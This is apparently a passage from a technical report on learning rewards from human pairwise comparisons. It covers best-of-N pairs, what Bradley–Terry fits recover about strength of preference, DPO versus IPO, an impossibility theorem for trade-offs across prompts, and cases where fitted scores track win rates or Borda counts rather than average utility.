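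Xu and colleagues tested the effect with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 supplied brief answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also took the place of human labelers, and preferred an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs, each with one answer of each kind, picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. Another, trained on 800 best-of-4 queries, each with three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5, did worse than chance. Xu and colleagues created this imbalance deliberately, and they report results for only this question, though they say that others gave similar results. Even so, the experiment shows that a change of format alone can reverse a majority preference in a real reward model.

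Pairs prevent this failure in ordinary RLHF and in DPO, but not in methods that use the policy's own log-probability for an output as its score. Suppose there are 10 ways to word an idea that 60% of people prefer and 100 ways to word the idea the rest prefer. If the policy matches the 60–40 split by making each popular wording one and a half times as likely as each unpopular one, it expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time. Long answers can be worded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour length.

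Adding an option can also reverse the result of RLHF. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated RLHF with two options, and the trained policy favoured the one the majority preferred. When the data included a third option, the policy gave nearly all its probability to the less popular of the original two.

### Choosing informative queries

In robotics, the person answering usually watches a few possible robot movements. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, studied pairs, best-of-many choices, rankings and scaled comparisons as ways to teach a robot what to aim for. Each answer provides much less information than a demonstration, in which the person shows the robot what to do at every step, so Bıyık has the robot choose questions that will gain as much information as possible from each answer.

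One measure of that gain is mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's goals were known. If two movements are almost identical, the answer is uncertain, but knowing the person's goals wouldn't make it much easier to predict, so the robot learns almost nothing from it. If one movement is obviously better, the robot can already predict the answer and again learns almost nothing. A best-of-k query yields its maximum of log₂ k bits only if the robot's current estimate gives all k movements an equal chance of being chosen and the person can easily tell which one is best.

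Well-chosen pairs can also replace one very large query. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding the answer a particular user would like best from a pool of 20 or 40. A single best-of-20 query would find the favourite in a pool of 20, but the user would have to read every answer. The system instead shows the current favourite beside the answer that could still beat it by the widest margin, given the user's earlier choices. It needs only a few such pairs because it treats every choice as free of error and discards any hypothesis about the user's taste that conflicts with one. As a result, a careless click can rule out the correct hypothesis.

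### Pairs built from the best of N

Many developers use best-of-N sampling to make training pairs. They label the best of N outputs "chosen" and one of the others "rejected". The rejected output may be a random one or the worst, though finding the worst requires a second judgement, as in best–worst scaling. With N = 2, this is an ordinary pairwise comparison. With a larger N, the judge answers a best-of-k query, which shows that the winner is preferred to each of the other N − 1 outputs, but the developer keeps only one of those pairs.

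Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what scores the Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs when the judge never makes a mistake. The mathematics is simplest if the rejected output is a separate, independent draw from the model. The learned score is then

ln(P_BoN / P_base) + a constant for the prompt,

where P_base is the probability that the model produces the output in one draw, and P_BoN is the probability that the output comes out best of N draws.

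This score depends on where an output stands among the model's other outputs. Let F be the share of the model's outputs that are no better than the one in question, and p the output's own probability. For the output to win, all N draws must be no better than it, and at least one must be the output itself. The probability of this is F^N − (F − p)^N. If p is small, as it is for almost any long text, this is close to N × p × F^(N−1). Dividing by p and taking logs gives the approximate gap between the scores of two outputs:

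(N − 1) × ln(F₁ / F₂).

For N = 4, an output at the 90th percentile scores 1.76 higher than one at the 50th (3 × ln(0.9/0.5)). The gap is the same whether the first output is slightly better or vastly better, because the formula contains no utilities. The gap also depends on N, so moving from N = 4 to N = 16 makes every gap five times as large even if people's preferences stay the same. The scores still put the outputs in the right order.

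In practice the rejected output comes from the same batch as the chosen one, so the chosen output is always truly better. The model can therefore always fit the data more closely by widening the gaps between their scores, and only its own limits stop the gaps from growing forever. For models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues proved that the gaps approach those of the independent case as N grows. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) if the rejected output is picked at random, and exponentially if it is the worst in the batch.

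A larger N widens the margin, or score gap, between any two outputs, so a given estimation error is less likely to reverse their order. But it reduces what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, meaning how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter later. An output of median quality is chosen half as often as the model produces it when N = 4, and about 1/2,000 as often when N = 16. Nearly every training pair then compares a top output with something else, so the pairs provide little evidence about the order of the outputs in the middle.

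Poor coverage is a problem with ordinary pairs too. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring output falls short of the best policy by a fixed amount on average, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. Lowering the scores of outputs that rarely appear in the data solves the problem in those cases.

The developer can also change which outputs the judge sees. The margin between two outputs grows faster with N if many of the model's outputs fall between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues therefore advise including many mediocre answers to help a reward model separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. On a safety dataset, accuracy rose when they sampled more low-scoring answers and fell sharply when they sampled more high-scoring ones. On school mathematics problems, sampling more top-scoring answers also lowered accuracy,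 probably because the model's answers were already so good that few near-misses remained.

They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce, so that each pair is more informative, and a smaller N with more pairs when labels are plentiful. In a simulation, large N did better with little data, but from 8,192 pairs onwards N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%. In a test with answers from the language model Llama-3.1-8B and an existing reward model as the judge, large N again helped most with little data, but small N only matched it as data grew. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

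For human labelers, that last result is less favourable to large N than it looks, because Pukdee and colleagues count choosing the best of 16 outputs as one label. Finding the winner by knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. The paper gives a maximum of log₂ N, which is the number of rounds. The 2,048 large queries therefore require 30,720 comparisons and 32,768 outputs to read, while the 8,192 pairs require 8,192 comparisons and 16,384 outputs. A large N is worthwhile when people can spot the best option quickly, as they often can with images. For long texts, the same labelers would probably achieve more by judging ordinary pairs.

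## How much strength of preference a fitted score recovers

For a judge who never errs, the score gaps that Pukdee and colleagues derived depend on how the outputs rank and on N, not on how strongly the judge prefers one output to another. Real judges err and change their minds, and the usual defence of the Bradley–Terry model is that the strength of their preferences can be inferred from this inconsistency.

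A single answer records only the winner, so strength of preference can only come from how often people choose each option across many answers.

### When strength matters

Picking the best answer to one prompt, as in best-of-N sampling, requires only scores that put the answers in the right order. Sun and Shen (2024) build on this point in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, arguing that a reward model need only match the true reward up to an order-preserving transformation. They propose ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as an alternative to Bradley–Terry fitting.

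Policy training is more sensitive than best-of-N sampling to the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose three answers score 2, 1 and 0. Cubing the scores gives 8, 1 and 0, and best-of-N sampling picks the same answer. But if the starting model gives the three answers equal probability, the ideal policy at β = 1 produces the top answer 67% of the time with the original scores and 99.9% of the time with the cubed ones.

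Strength of preference matters more when nobody knows in advance how good an output will turn out to be. Suppose a model can give either a confident answer, which is right with probability p, or a hedged one. People prefer a correct confident answer to a hedged one, and a hedged one to a wrong one, whether the question is about a film's release date or a drug dose. But how high p must be for the confident answer to be the better bet depends on how strong those preferences are. Let the correct answer be worth 10 and the hedged one 8. If a wrong answer is worth 0, as it might be for the film, p must be above 80%. If a wrong answer is worth −100, as it might be for the drug, p must be above about 98%.

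Strength of preference also matters when improving the answer to one prompt worsens the answer to another. A single network answers every prompt, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how much it can change overall. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) therefore describes training as a choice from a limited set of feasible models. Training maximises the average score across prompts, so a gap of 4 between the scores of two answers to a tax question counts as much as gaps of 1 on four requests for poems. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt does no harm, but multiplying those scores by ten gives that prompt ten times too much weight.

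### The argument from choice frequencies

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes people's answers as noisy reflections of each item's underlying strength. Suppose people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and that the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. Write u for utility and c for how consistently a person chooses. Then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = c × (u(A) − u(B)),

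where P is the probability of choosing A over B. The log-odds are proportional to the difference in utility, so a developer who knows the frequencies can work out the relative sizes of the gaps.

For the two readers from the start of the report, the gaps from A to B and from B to C are 1 and 7 for Reader 1, and 7 and 1 for Reader 2. With c = 0.5, Reader 1 picks A over B 62% of the time and B over C 97% of the time, and these percentages are swapped for Reader 2. The fitted gaps are 0.5 and 3.5 for Reader 1, and 3.5 and 0.5 for Reader 2, which preserves the 1 to 7 ratio between the smaller and larger gap. If neither reader ever made a mistake, both would always pick A over B and B over C, and the data could not distinguish them.

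Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove a version of this result. They assume that a person's implicit preference distribution gives each output x a weight p(x), and that the person chooses outputs in proportion to these weights, which is Luce's rule. With enough comparisons, the fitted score equals ln p(x) plus a constant. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons by an annotator who follows this rule, the reward model recovered the distribution closely.

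The argument requires the developer to know the shape of the errors. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons identify rewards up to an added constant when the link function, which turns a reward difference into a choice probability, is known. Suppose people choose the better option 75% of the time in one pair and 99.9% in another. Under Bradley–Terry the second reward gap is 6.3 times the first, but under Thurstone's model with normally distributed errors it is 4.6 times. The two frequencies alone can't show which ratio is right. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model of uncertain quality, but only under specific assumptions about the distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating Bradley–Terry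 as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

The developer must also know which quantity people are comparing. In robotics, the usual assumption is that people add up the reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes instead that people judge by regret, meaning how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done. A robot walking towards its goal and one walking away may have earned the same reward so far, but most people would prefer the first. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons identify the best policies if people choose by regret and the developer assumes they do. If people choose by summed reward, even unlimited comparisons may fail to identify the best policies when the developer assumes correctly how people choose.

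Dumoulin and colleagues found a similar problem with text. They built an artificial annotator from a language model trained only on long sentences, and had it choose between sentences in proportion to the probability the model gave each one. The annotator chose short sentences over long ones about 97% of the time, although the model almost never wrote them. This happened because every extra word lowers a sentence's total probability. When they adjusted the rule for length, the rate at which it chose short sentences fell to about 5%. A lopsided choice frequency can therefore come from the choice rule and have little to do with what the annotator favours.

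### One label per pair

To estimate how often one option is preferred to another, a developer would ideally show the same pair to many people, or to one person many times. Real datasets typically contain one answer per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, and the winner's observed frequency after one answer is always 100%.

The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−d))),

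where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is 0.31 at d = 1, 0.007 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10. It never reaches zero, so for a pair with a unanimous record, as for the error-free best-of-N pairs, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Something else has to stop it growing, such as a penalty on large scores, the limits of the network, or an early end to training.

If the developer adds a penalty of (λ/2) × d² to the loss and fits a single answer, the size of the gap d depends on the developer's choice of λ, not on the labeler's strength of preference. The best-fitting gap is 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001.

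However, a reward model fits all its pairs jointly. If labelers see many similar pairs and choose the more concise answer in 70% of them, the model can learn a score gap of about 0.85 for such pairs without seeing any of them twice. Reward models generalise through this pooling, which makes moderate gaps more meaningful than the single-pair calculation suggests.

Pooling helps less with strong preferences, so the preferences that matter most in a trade-off are the hardest to measure. A 99% choice rate implies a score gap of 4.6, and a 99.9% rate implies 6.9. At the 99% rate, 100 independent answers have a 37% chance of all agreeing, and at the 99.9% rate they have a 90% chance. Even 100 answers to essentially the same question may therefore not be enough for the developer to tell the two gaps apart.

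### Deterministic preferences in DPO

Infinite gaps are a particular danger in DPO, which has no separate reward model to keep scores moderate. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two outputs, one of which people always prefer. The Bradley–Terry gap between their scores is infinite, and it stays infinite when divided by β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. However large β is, the ideal policy never produces the rejected output, so the penalty has no effect.

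This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an output, there is about a 50% chance that three randomly chosen labelers will all prefer it, making the preference look unanimous. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the same mistake of inferring a preference probability of 1 from the observed labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less because its reward models underfit the data, giving finite scores where infinite ones would fit best, so the penalty still has some effect.

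Log-odds also give near-unanimous choices a great deal of influence. Raising an output's win rate from 50% to 73% increases its log-odds by 1, and so does raising it from 98% to 99.3%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the win probability itself and so cannot produce infinite rewards. Suppose the starting model produces two outputs equally often and people always prefer the first. Under IPO, the ideal policy produces the first with probability

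1 / (1 + exp(−1 / (2β))).

This is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. Under DPO it is 100% in every case.

They also ran small tests with three possible outputs. When the data contained one comparison of each pair and the answers formed a consistent order, DPO converged on the winner at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when the penalty was strong. DPO also reduced the probability of an output that had never won to zero. Outputs that never win are likely to be common in real data, since most possible outputs appear rarely or never. The tests did not involve language models, and developers often stop DPO training before it converges.

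IPO limits the gap but does not recover strength of preference. Its loss pulls every recorded comparison towards the same target, a log-ratio of 1/(2β) between winner and loser, whether the loser has a clumsy phrase or a dangerous error. Repeated and conflicting comparisons can produce different gaps, but those gaps reflect win rates. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO keeps the ratio between two outputs' probabilities close to its starting value, but not the probabilities themselves. With too few comparisons, many policies fit equally well, including some far from the starting model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves give an example in which an output never appears in the comparisons, so its probability can take many values without affecting the loss.

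### Other causes of a lopsided choice

More labels would fix the sampling problem, but even a perfectly measured frequency can be misleading about strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response that differs from its rival only by an obvious spelling error with one that gives dangerously incorrect medical advice. Almost everyone rejects both, and if labelers reject each 99% of the time, Bradley–Terry gives both the same score gap of ln 99, about 4.6.

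This could happen if people can spot either flaw at once, because the remaining 1% may then be slips, such as pressing the wrong button, which have nothing to do with what is at stake. The 10% allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used makes the fit less sensitive to slips, but two flaws with the same rejection rate still get the same gap. Whitfill and Slocum also asked labelers how much they would pay for improvements, and scores fitted to choices predicted these amounts poorly.

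An important difference can also look small if it is hard to notice. Suppose two long answers to a tax question are equally well written, but one contains an error that would cost the reader thousands of pounds. If few labelers notice the error, they may choose the better answer only 55% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.2 between the fitted scores. Better-informed labelers would produce a larger gap, although the error would cost the reader the same amount.

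Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, examines the assumption that choice frequencies depend only on where each option lies on a single scale of utility. The paper uses data from an earlier experiment on snacks:

| Choice | Observed share choosing the first |
|---|---|
| KitKat or M&M's | 84% |
| M&M's or Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| KitKat or Fruit Snacks | 61% |

Bradley–Terry gaps add up, so the first two rows imply that KitKat leads Fruit Snacks by 1.66 + 0.32, or 1.98. That gap corresponds to an 88% share for KitKat, but the observed share was 61%. A developer who saw only those two rows would overestimate how strongly this group prefers KitKat to Fruit Snacks.

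People may find it harder to compare chocolate with fruit than one chocolate with another, but Si shows that differences in taste can produce exactly the same numbers even if nobody makes a mistake. For instance, 58% of people might rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 3% might put Fruit Snacks between the two chocolates, and the other 39% might put Fruit Snacks first, with most of them preferring KitKat to M&M's. A 60% share gives the same fitted gap whether everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 or 60% of people always choose A, although in the second case the gap is unrelated to how strongly anyone prefers A.

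Some patterns of choices can distinguish difficulty in comparing options from differences between people. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, a single person who finds A and C hard to compare could produce the data, but no mixture of people whose choices depend only on utility gaps could. In the two datasets Si tested, on snacks and on image similarity, differences between people explained the departures from the simple model better than difficulty did. Neither dataset involved judging AI outputs, where difficulty may matter more because the texts are long and errors are easy to miss.

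Treating such frequencies as if they fitted the model can lose a learner a lot of reward. Shi and colleagues analysed a learner that receives comparisons over K rounds, where each source's choice probabilities can depart from an ideal judge's by at most ω in total. In one case they constructed, a learner that ignores these departures loses reward on the order of ω × √K, up to a maximum on the order of K. Their method reduces the influence of unreliable comparisons, and with M sources its loss is on the order of √(K/M) + ω. They show that no method can avoid the extra loss of ω in the worst case, so more sources of feedback stop helping once systematic departures dominate.

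### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum proved a limit that holds however many labels are collected. If the data records which of two responses to a prompt the developer prefers, no algorithm using only this data can select the developer's most preferred model for every possible set of feasible models and every possible preference. This is true even if the preferences must satisfy the standard conditions of expected-utility theory.

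The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose only two models are feasible and they differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and Model 2 writes the better poem.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which response to each prompt is better. A health service cares more about the medical question and prefers Model 1 overall. A poetry site cares more about the poem and prefers Model 2.
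3. Every comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so the two developers give identical answers and produce identical datasets.
4. An algorithm given identical data returns the same model to both. Whichever model it returns, one of the developers preferred the other.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because the algorithm would still be wrong at least half the time for one of the developers. The theorem applies to RLHF, DPO and any more sophisticated method whenever the data has this form.

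The theorem still allows comparisons to be enough when one feasible model is best on every prompt, because there is then nothing to trade off. Its proof also assumes error-free answers. A defender of Bradley–Terry can reply that with real labelers, the health service would show its stronger preference on the medical question through more consistent choices. The theorem does not rule this out. The argument against that reply depends on the evidence about single labels, slips, difficulty and disagreement.

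If the developers in the proof compared the two models as wholes, one answer would be enough to choose between them, even though it names only the winner. But comparing whole models requires knowing how both behave on many prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose chatbots.

They illustrate the cost of getting a trade-off wrong with three prompts. One model has better spelling and style, and wins two prompts by 0.2 each. The other avoids a critical medical error and wins the third prompt by 100. The polished model has a win rate of 67%, but choosing it changes average utility by

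(0.2 + 0.2 − 100) / 3 = −33.2.

Whether Bradley–Terry scores would prevent this mistake depends on how people choose. With c = 1, people would choose the better answer 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2, while practically everyone would reject the medical error. The fitted scores would then favour the safer model, even if they greatly underestimated the gap of 100. If labelers instead reject a spelling mistake as reliably as a medical one, 99% of the time, the three fitted gaps are +4.6, +4.6 and −4.6. These average +1.5 in favour of the polished model, so training would push towards the wrong model.

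Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run to see whether training makes trade-offs between prompts. The overall loss fell, but 27% of prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start. They take this as evidence that DPO makes trade-offs without information on which ones are worthwhile.

Disagreement over labels could also explain this figure. DPO normally begins with the policy equal to the starting model, so every example has an initial loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A higher final loss means the policy has moved towards the rejected response relative to the chosen one. The policy therefore moved in the labeled direction on about 73% of examples, which is within the 63% to 77% range of agreement rates that Casper and colleagues cite. If a quarter of the labels went against what most people prefer, a policy that followed the majority on every example would produce nearly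 the same result without any trade-offs.

The 27% could also include ordinary failures to generalise, since the examples were not in the training data. The figure comes from one run, and sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way. A higher loss does not show that the policy's responses got worse, or that any declines outweighed the improvements. Trade-offs between prompts are very plausible in a network with shared parameters, but this measurement doesn't show how common or how harmful they are.

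### Lotteries and the limits of identification

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what a developer could learn about a reward function from unlimited data. The system it studies moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step. A trajectory is a complete run, a fragment is part of one, and the return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted. A judge with a single reward function makes the comparisons.

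| Unlimited choices between | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with no errors | At least the scale of the rewards; in some environments, everything except their order and which are zero |
| Complete trajectories, with no errors | At least an added constant and the scale of the returns |
| Fragments, with Bradley–Terry errors | Nothing about the rewards of possible steps |
| Complete trajectories, with Bradley–Terry errors | An added constant in the returns |
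| Lotteries over complete trajectories, with no errors | An added constant and the scale of the returns |

The table leaves out rewards for steps that can never occur, which none of these kinds of data can reveal. Its entries for noisy choices hold only if the developer knows how noisy the judge is. Otherwise, the developer can't separate c from the size of the utilities, so the scale is lost as well.

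Error-free choices between fragments sometimes reveal more than an order, because the rewards of the steps in a fragment add up. If someone prefers one good step to three mediocre ones, the good step's reward must be larger than the other three combined. Comparisons between two answers to a single prompt involve no such sums, so they reveal little more than an order.

Noisy choices are more informative than error-free ones in these results because, as with the two readers, when errors depend on the gap between the options, you can infer the gap's size from how often errors occur. Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data, and would not hold for many other kinds of error. They also find that most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the developer only wants the best policy for one fixed environment. The exception is error-free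 comparisons, where the ambiguity can still matter because knowing the order of outcomes is not enough to choose the best action when its outcome is uncertain, as in the example of the film and the drug dose above.

Lotteries provide cardinal information without relying on errors. A lottery here is a set of outcomes with known probabilities, and the underlying theory comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. To place the hedged answer on a scale from the wrong answer at 0 to the correct one at 1, ask whether someone would rather have the hedged answer for certain or a confident answer that is right with probability p. Then adjust p until they have no preference. At that point

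u(hedged) = p × u(correct) + (1 − p) × u(wrong),

so the hedged answer's place on the scale is p itself. For the film it is 0.80 and for the drug dose 0.98. Each reply still names only the preferred option, so these are pairwise comparisons. If someone answers consistently, halving the range of p seven times narrows it to less than one percentage point.

Separate lotteries for the film and the drug do not show how much a better film answer matters relative to a better drug answer, because each question has its own scale from 0 to 1. Comparing the two requires lotteries that include both prompts. A language model already resembles such a lottery, since it gives each possible response to each prompt a probability. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if a developer's preferences between all possible models satisfy the expected-utility conditions, those preferences determine the utility of every response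 up to one common scale and a separate constant for each prompt. This is the information needed to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another.

The method requires people to consistently treat a 98% chance differently from a 99% chance, even when the outcomes are long texts they would have to read first. Whitfill and Slocum leave inferring ratings from such lottery choices to future work.

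## Why comparisons can favour a high median over a high average

Someone choosing between two lotteries can take the odds into account, but labelers more often see one result from each option and say which is better. An option that usually wins by a little can therefore score higher than one that wins less often but by far more. Casper and colleagues claim more generally that training on comparisons leads to policies with high median performance rather than high average performance.

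### A worked example

Their example has two types of action, A and B. An evaluator always judges A to be worth 1, but judges B to be worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, where the evaluator overlooks what is good about it. B has the higher average, 4, but its median is 0, and A wins 60% of comparisons.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.1. The ideal policy then multiplies the even odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and picks A 98% of the time. Its average value is

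0.983 × 1 + 0.017 × 4 ≈ 1.05.

The starting model averaged 2.5, so training cut the average by more than half. With β = 1, the policy would pick A 60% of the time and average 2.2, so in this example a weaker penalty lowers the average further.

Changing the 10 to 1,000 leaves every label the same. B now averages 400, but A still wins 60% of comparisons and the policy still picks it 98% of the time. If the 10 were a 2, B would average 0.8 and A would be the right choice. B has the higher average whenever its good cases are worth more than 2.5, and the labels don't show whether they're worth that much.

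The example works only because the reward model can't distinguish B's good cases from its bad ones. If it could, it would score the good cases above A and the bad ones below, and a policy that chose the higher-scoring option each time would average 4.6. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's answer but isn't given to the reward model. This can be who answered, which criterion they had in mind, a momentary misjudgement, or a fact that only the labeler could see.

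"Overlooked" can also mean that B is worth 10 every time but the evaluator usually misses it. Choosing A then gives up 9 in value per action. Averaging the evaluator's scores would also undervalue B, at 4, but would still rank it above A.

### Rare losses

The same mechanism can make a bad option look good. Suppose an option gains 1 in 95% of cases and loses 100 in the other 5%, while the alternative is always worth 0. The risky option averages

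0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05,

yet it wins 95% of comparisons. The fitted gap is ln 19, or 2.9, in its favour. From equal starting probabilities, the ideal policy picks it 95% of the time at β = 1 and practically always at β = 0.1.

The earlier question about a drug dose has this structure. A correct confident answer was worth 10, a hedged answer 8 and a wrong confident answer −100. Suppose 95% of a model's confident answers are right and labelers check every one. Confident answers then beat hedged ones 95% of the time, although they average only 4.5, compared with 8 for hedged answers. A reward model trained on these comparisons will learn to favour confidence unless it can recognise the wrong answers and score them low.

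Labelers in these examples judge after they know the result. If they knew the odds and chose between the options beforehand, they could turn down the bad bet. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) studies such advance choices between robot actions with uncertain outcomes. It points out that the usual methods assume people choose by expected utility, and so can confuse what people value with how they weigh uncertainty.

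The paper's alternative is cumulative prospect theory, a model from psychology in which people give losses more weight than gains and overweight small probabilities. Under the theory's standard formula, with the parameter values the paper uses for one type of simulated user, the bad bet is as unattractive as a certain loss of about 7.7, nearly twice the average loss. Asking people to compare the options in advance can therefore lead to too much caution instead of too little.

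### Win rates and medians

"Median" is shorthand here, because comparisons favour the option that wins more than half the time. That option also has the higher median if one of the two options always has the same value, as in both examples so far. If both options vary, the one that wins more often can have the lower median.

Suppose X is worth 0 in 49% of cases and 5 in 51%, while Y is worth 4 in 60% and 6 in 40%. X has a median of 5 and Y a median of 4. If their values are independent, Y wins whenever X is worth 0, and also when X is worth 5 and Y is worth 6:

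0.49 + 0.51 × 0.40 ≈ 0.69.

Y therefore wins 69% of comparisons even though its median is lower. Its average is higher, 4.8 against 2.55, so here comparisons favour the higher average over the higher median.

Even the 69% depends on the two options' values being independent. If the same circumstances affect both options, Y's win rate can be anywhere from 49% to 89% without any change in how often each option takes each value. It is 49% if Y is worth 6 only when X is worth 0, so Y then loses most comparisons to an option with about half its average.

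Win rates need not produce a consistent order. Suppose option A is equally likely to have a value of 2, 4 or 9, option B a value of 1, 6 or 8, and option C a value of 3, 5 or 7. In independent comparisons, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Ranking by median can't produce such a cycle because each option has a single median. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a rule from earlier research that prefers whichever policy is more likely to give the better result, and warns that such cycles can leave the rule without a well-defined best policy. The Bradley–Terry model must give each option a single score, and in this case it gives all three the same score.

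### The Borda count theorem

With more than two options, an option's fitted score depends on how it does against all the others. The Borda count, which comes from voting theory, measures this. Here it is the average probability that an option beats the options people compare it with. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when there is hidden context, fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count.

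The reason lies in the condition that the best-fitting scores satisfy. For every option a,

sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = sum over b of P(a beats b).

If a meets every other option once, the left side is the number of wins the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Raising a's score raises the predicted number, so the option with more actual wins gets a higher fitted score, whether it wins by beating strong rivals narrowly or weak ones reliably.

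The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs sampled uniformly from all the options, and a reward model that can give every option any score. The fitted scores must also be finite, which a penalty on the squared scores guarantees without changing the result. The theorem covers only the order of the scores, so the gaps between them need not be proportional to gaps in Borda count.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation back to Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They also extend it to outputs drawn from any distribution, giving common outputs more weight in the average.

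Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed the following case to show how far the Borda count can depart from average utility. The option names are changed here, and the last column gives the scores that solve the equation, with R set to zero.

| Option | Value in 60% of cases | Value in 30% | Value in 10% | Average | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
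| Q | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

(The Borda counts include half a win for each option against itself.) P beats Q in 60% of comparisons and has both the higher average and the higher median. In every pair in the table, the option with the higher average wins most of the comparisons. Q still gets a higher fitted score than P, because Q beats R 90% of the time and P beats R only 60%. The fitted scores predict that P will lose to Q 54% of the time.

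If the starting model gives P and Q equal probability and β = 0.1, the ideal policy produces Q 81% of the time and P 19%. Its average utility is 3.4, slightly below the starting model's 3.6 and far below the 6 it would get by always choosing P.

This result depends on how often R appears. If R makes up less than a quarter of the outputs that labelers compare, instead of a third, P gets the highest score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits people's choices exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution of outputs in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this happens because fitting minimises the mismatch between actual and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often labelers compare it.

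A second round of data collection can therefore correct the first. The policy in the example has almost stopped producing R, so new comparisons between its outputs would put P above Q. However, a second round doesn't always help. The example from Casper and colleagues has only two options, and A wins 60% of comparisons in every round.

### When the order matches average utility

An option's utility can be written as its average plus noise from the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted scores put options in order of average utility if this noise is independent between options, has the same distribution for all of them and meets a mild technical condition. Normal and uniform noise both meet that condition. Thurstone's theory of momentary variation in judgement satisfies all three conditions when the variation is equally large for every item.

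Uneven odds do not by themselves make comparisons favour the option with the lower average. For example, B could still be worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in 60%, while A varies in the same way around its own average of 1, so that it is worth 7 in 40% of cases and −3 in 60%. If the two vary independently, B wins 76% of comparisons. A won in the original example because its value was fixed while B's varied widely.

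The conditions are plausible for outputs of the same kind, such as two summaries of one article by the same model, where the main source of noise is changes in the labeler's attention. They are less plausible when one output is safe and the other is risky, such as a hedged answer and a confident one.

Outside such conditions, no way of processing the comparisons can guarantee the right order. The proof compares two possible worlds in which one option is always worth 0. In the first world, the other option is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, for an average of 1. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth 1 or −3, for an average of −1. Labelers choose the varying option half the time in both worlds, so the data are identical even though the better option differs. A deterministic algorithm therefore returns the same scores for both worlds and must be wrong in at least one.

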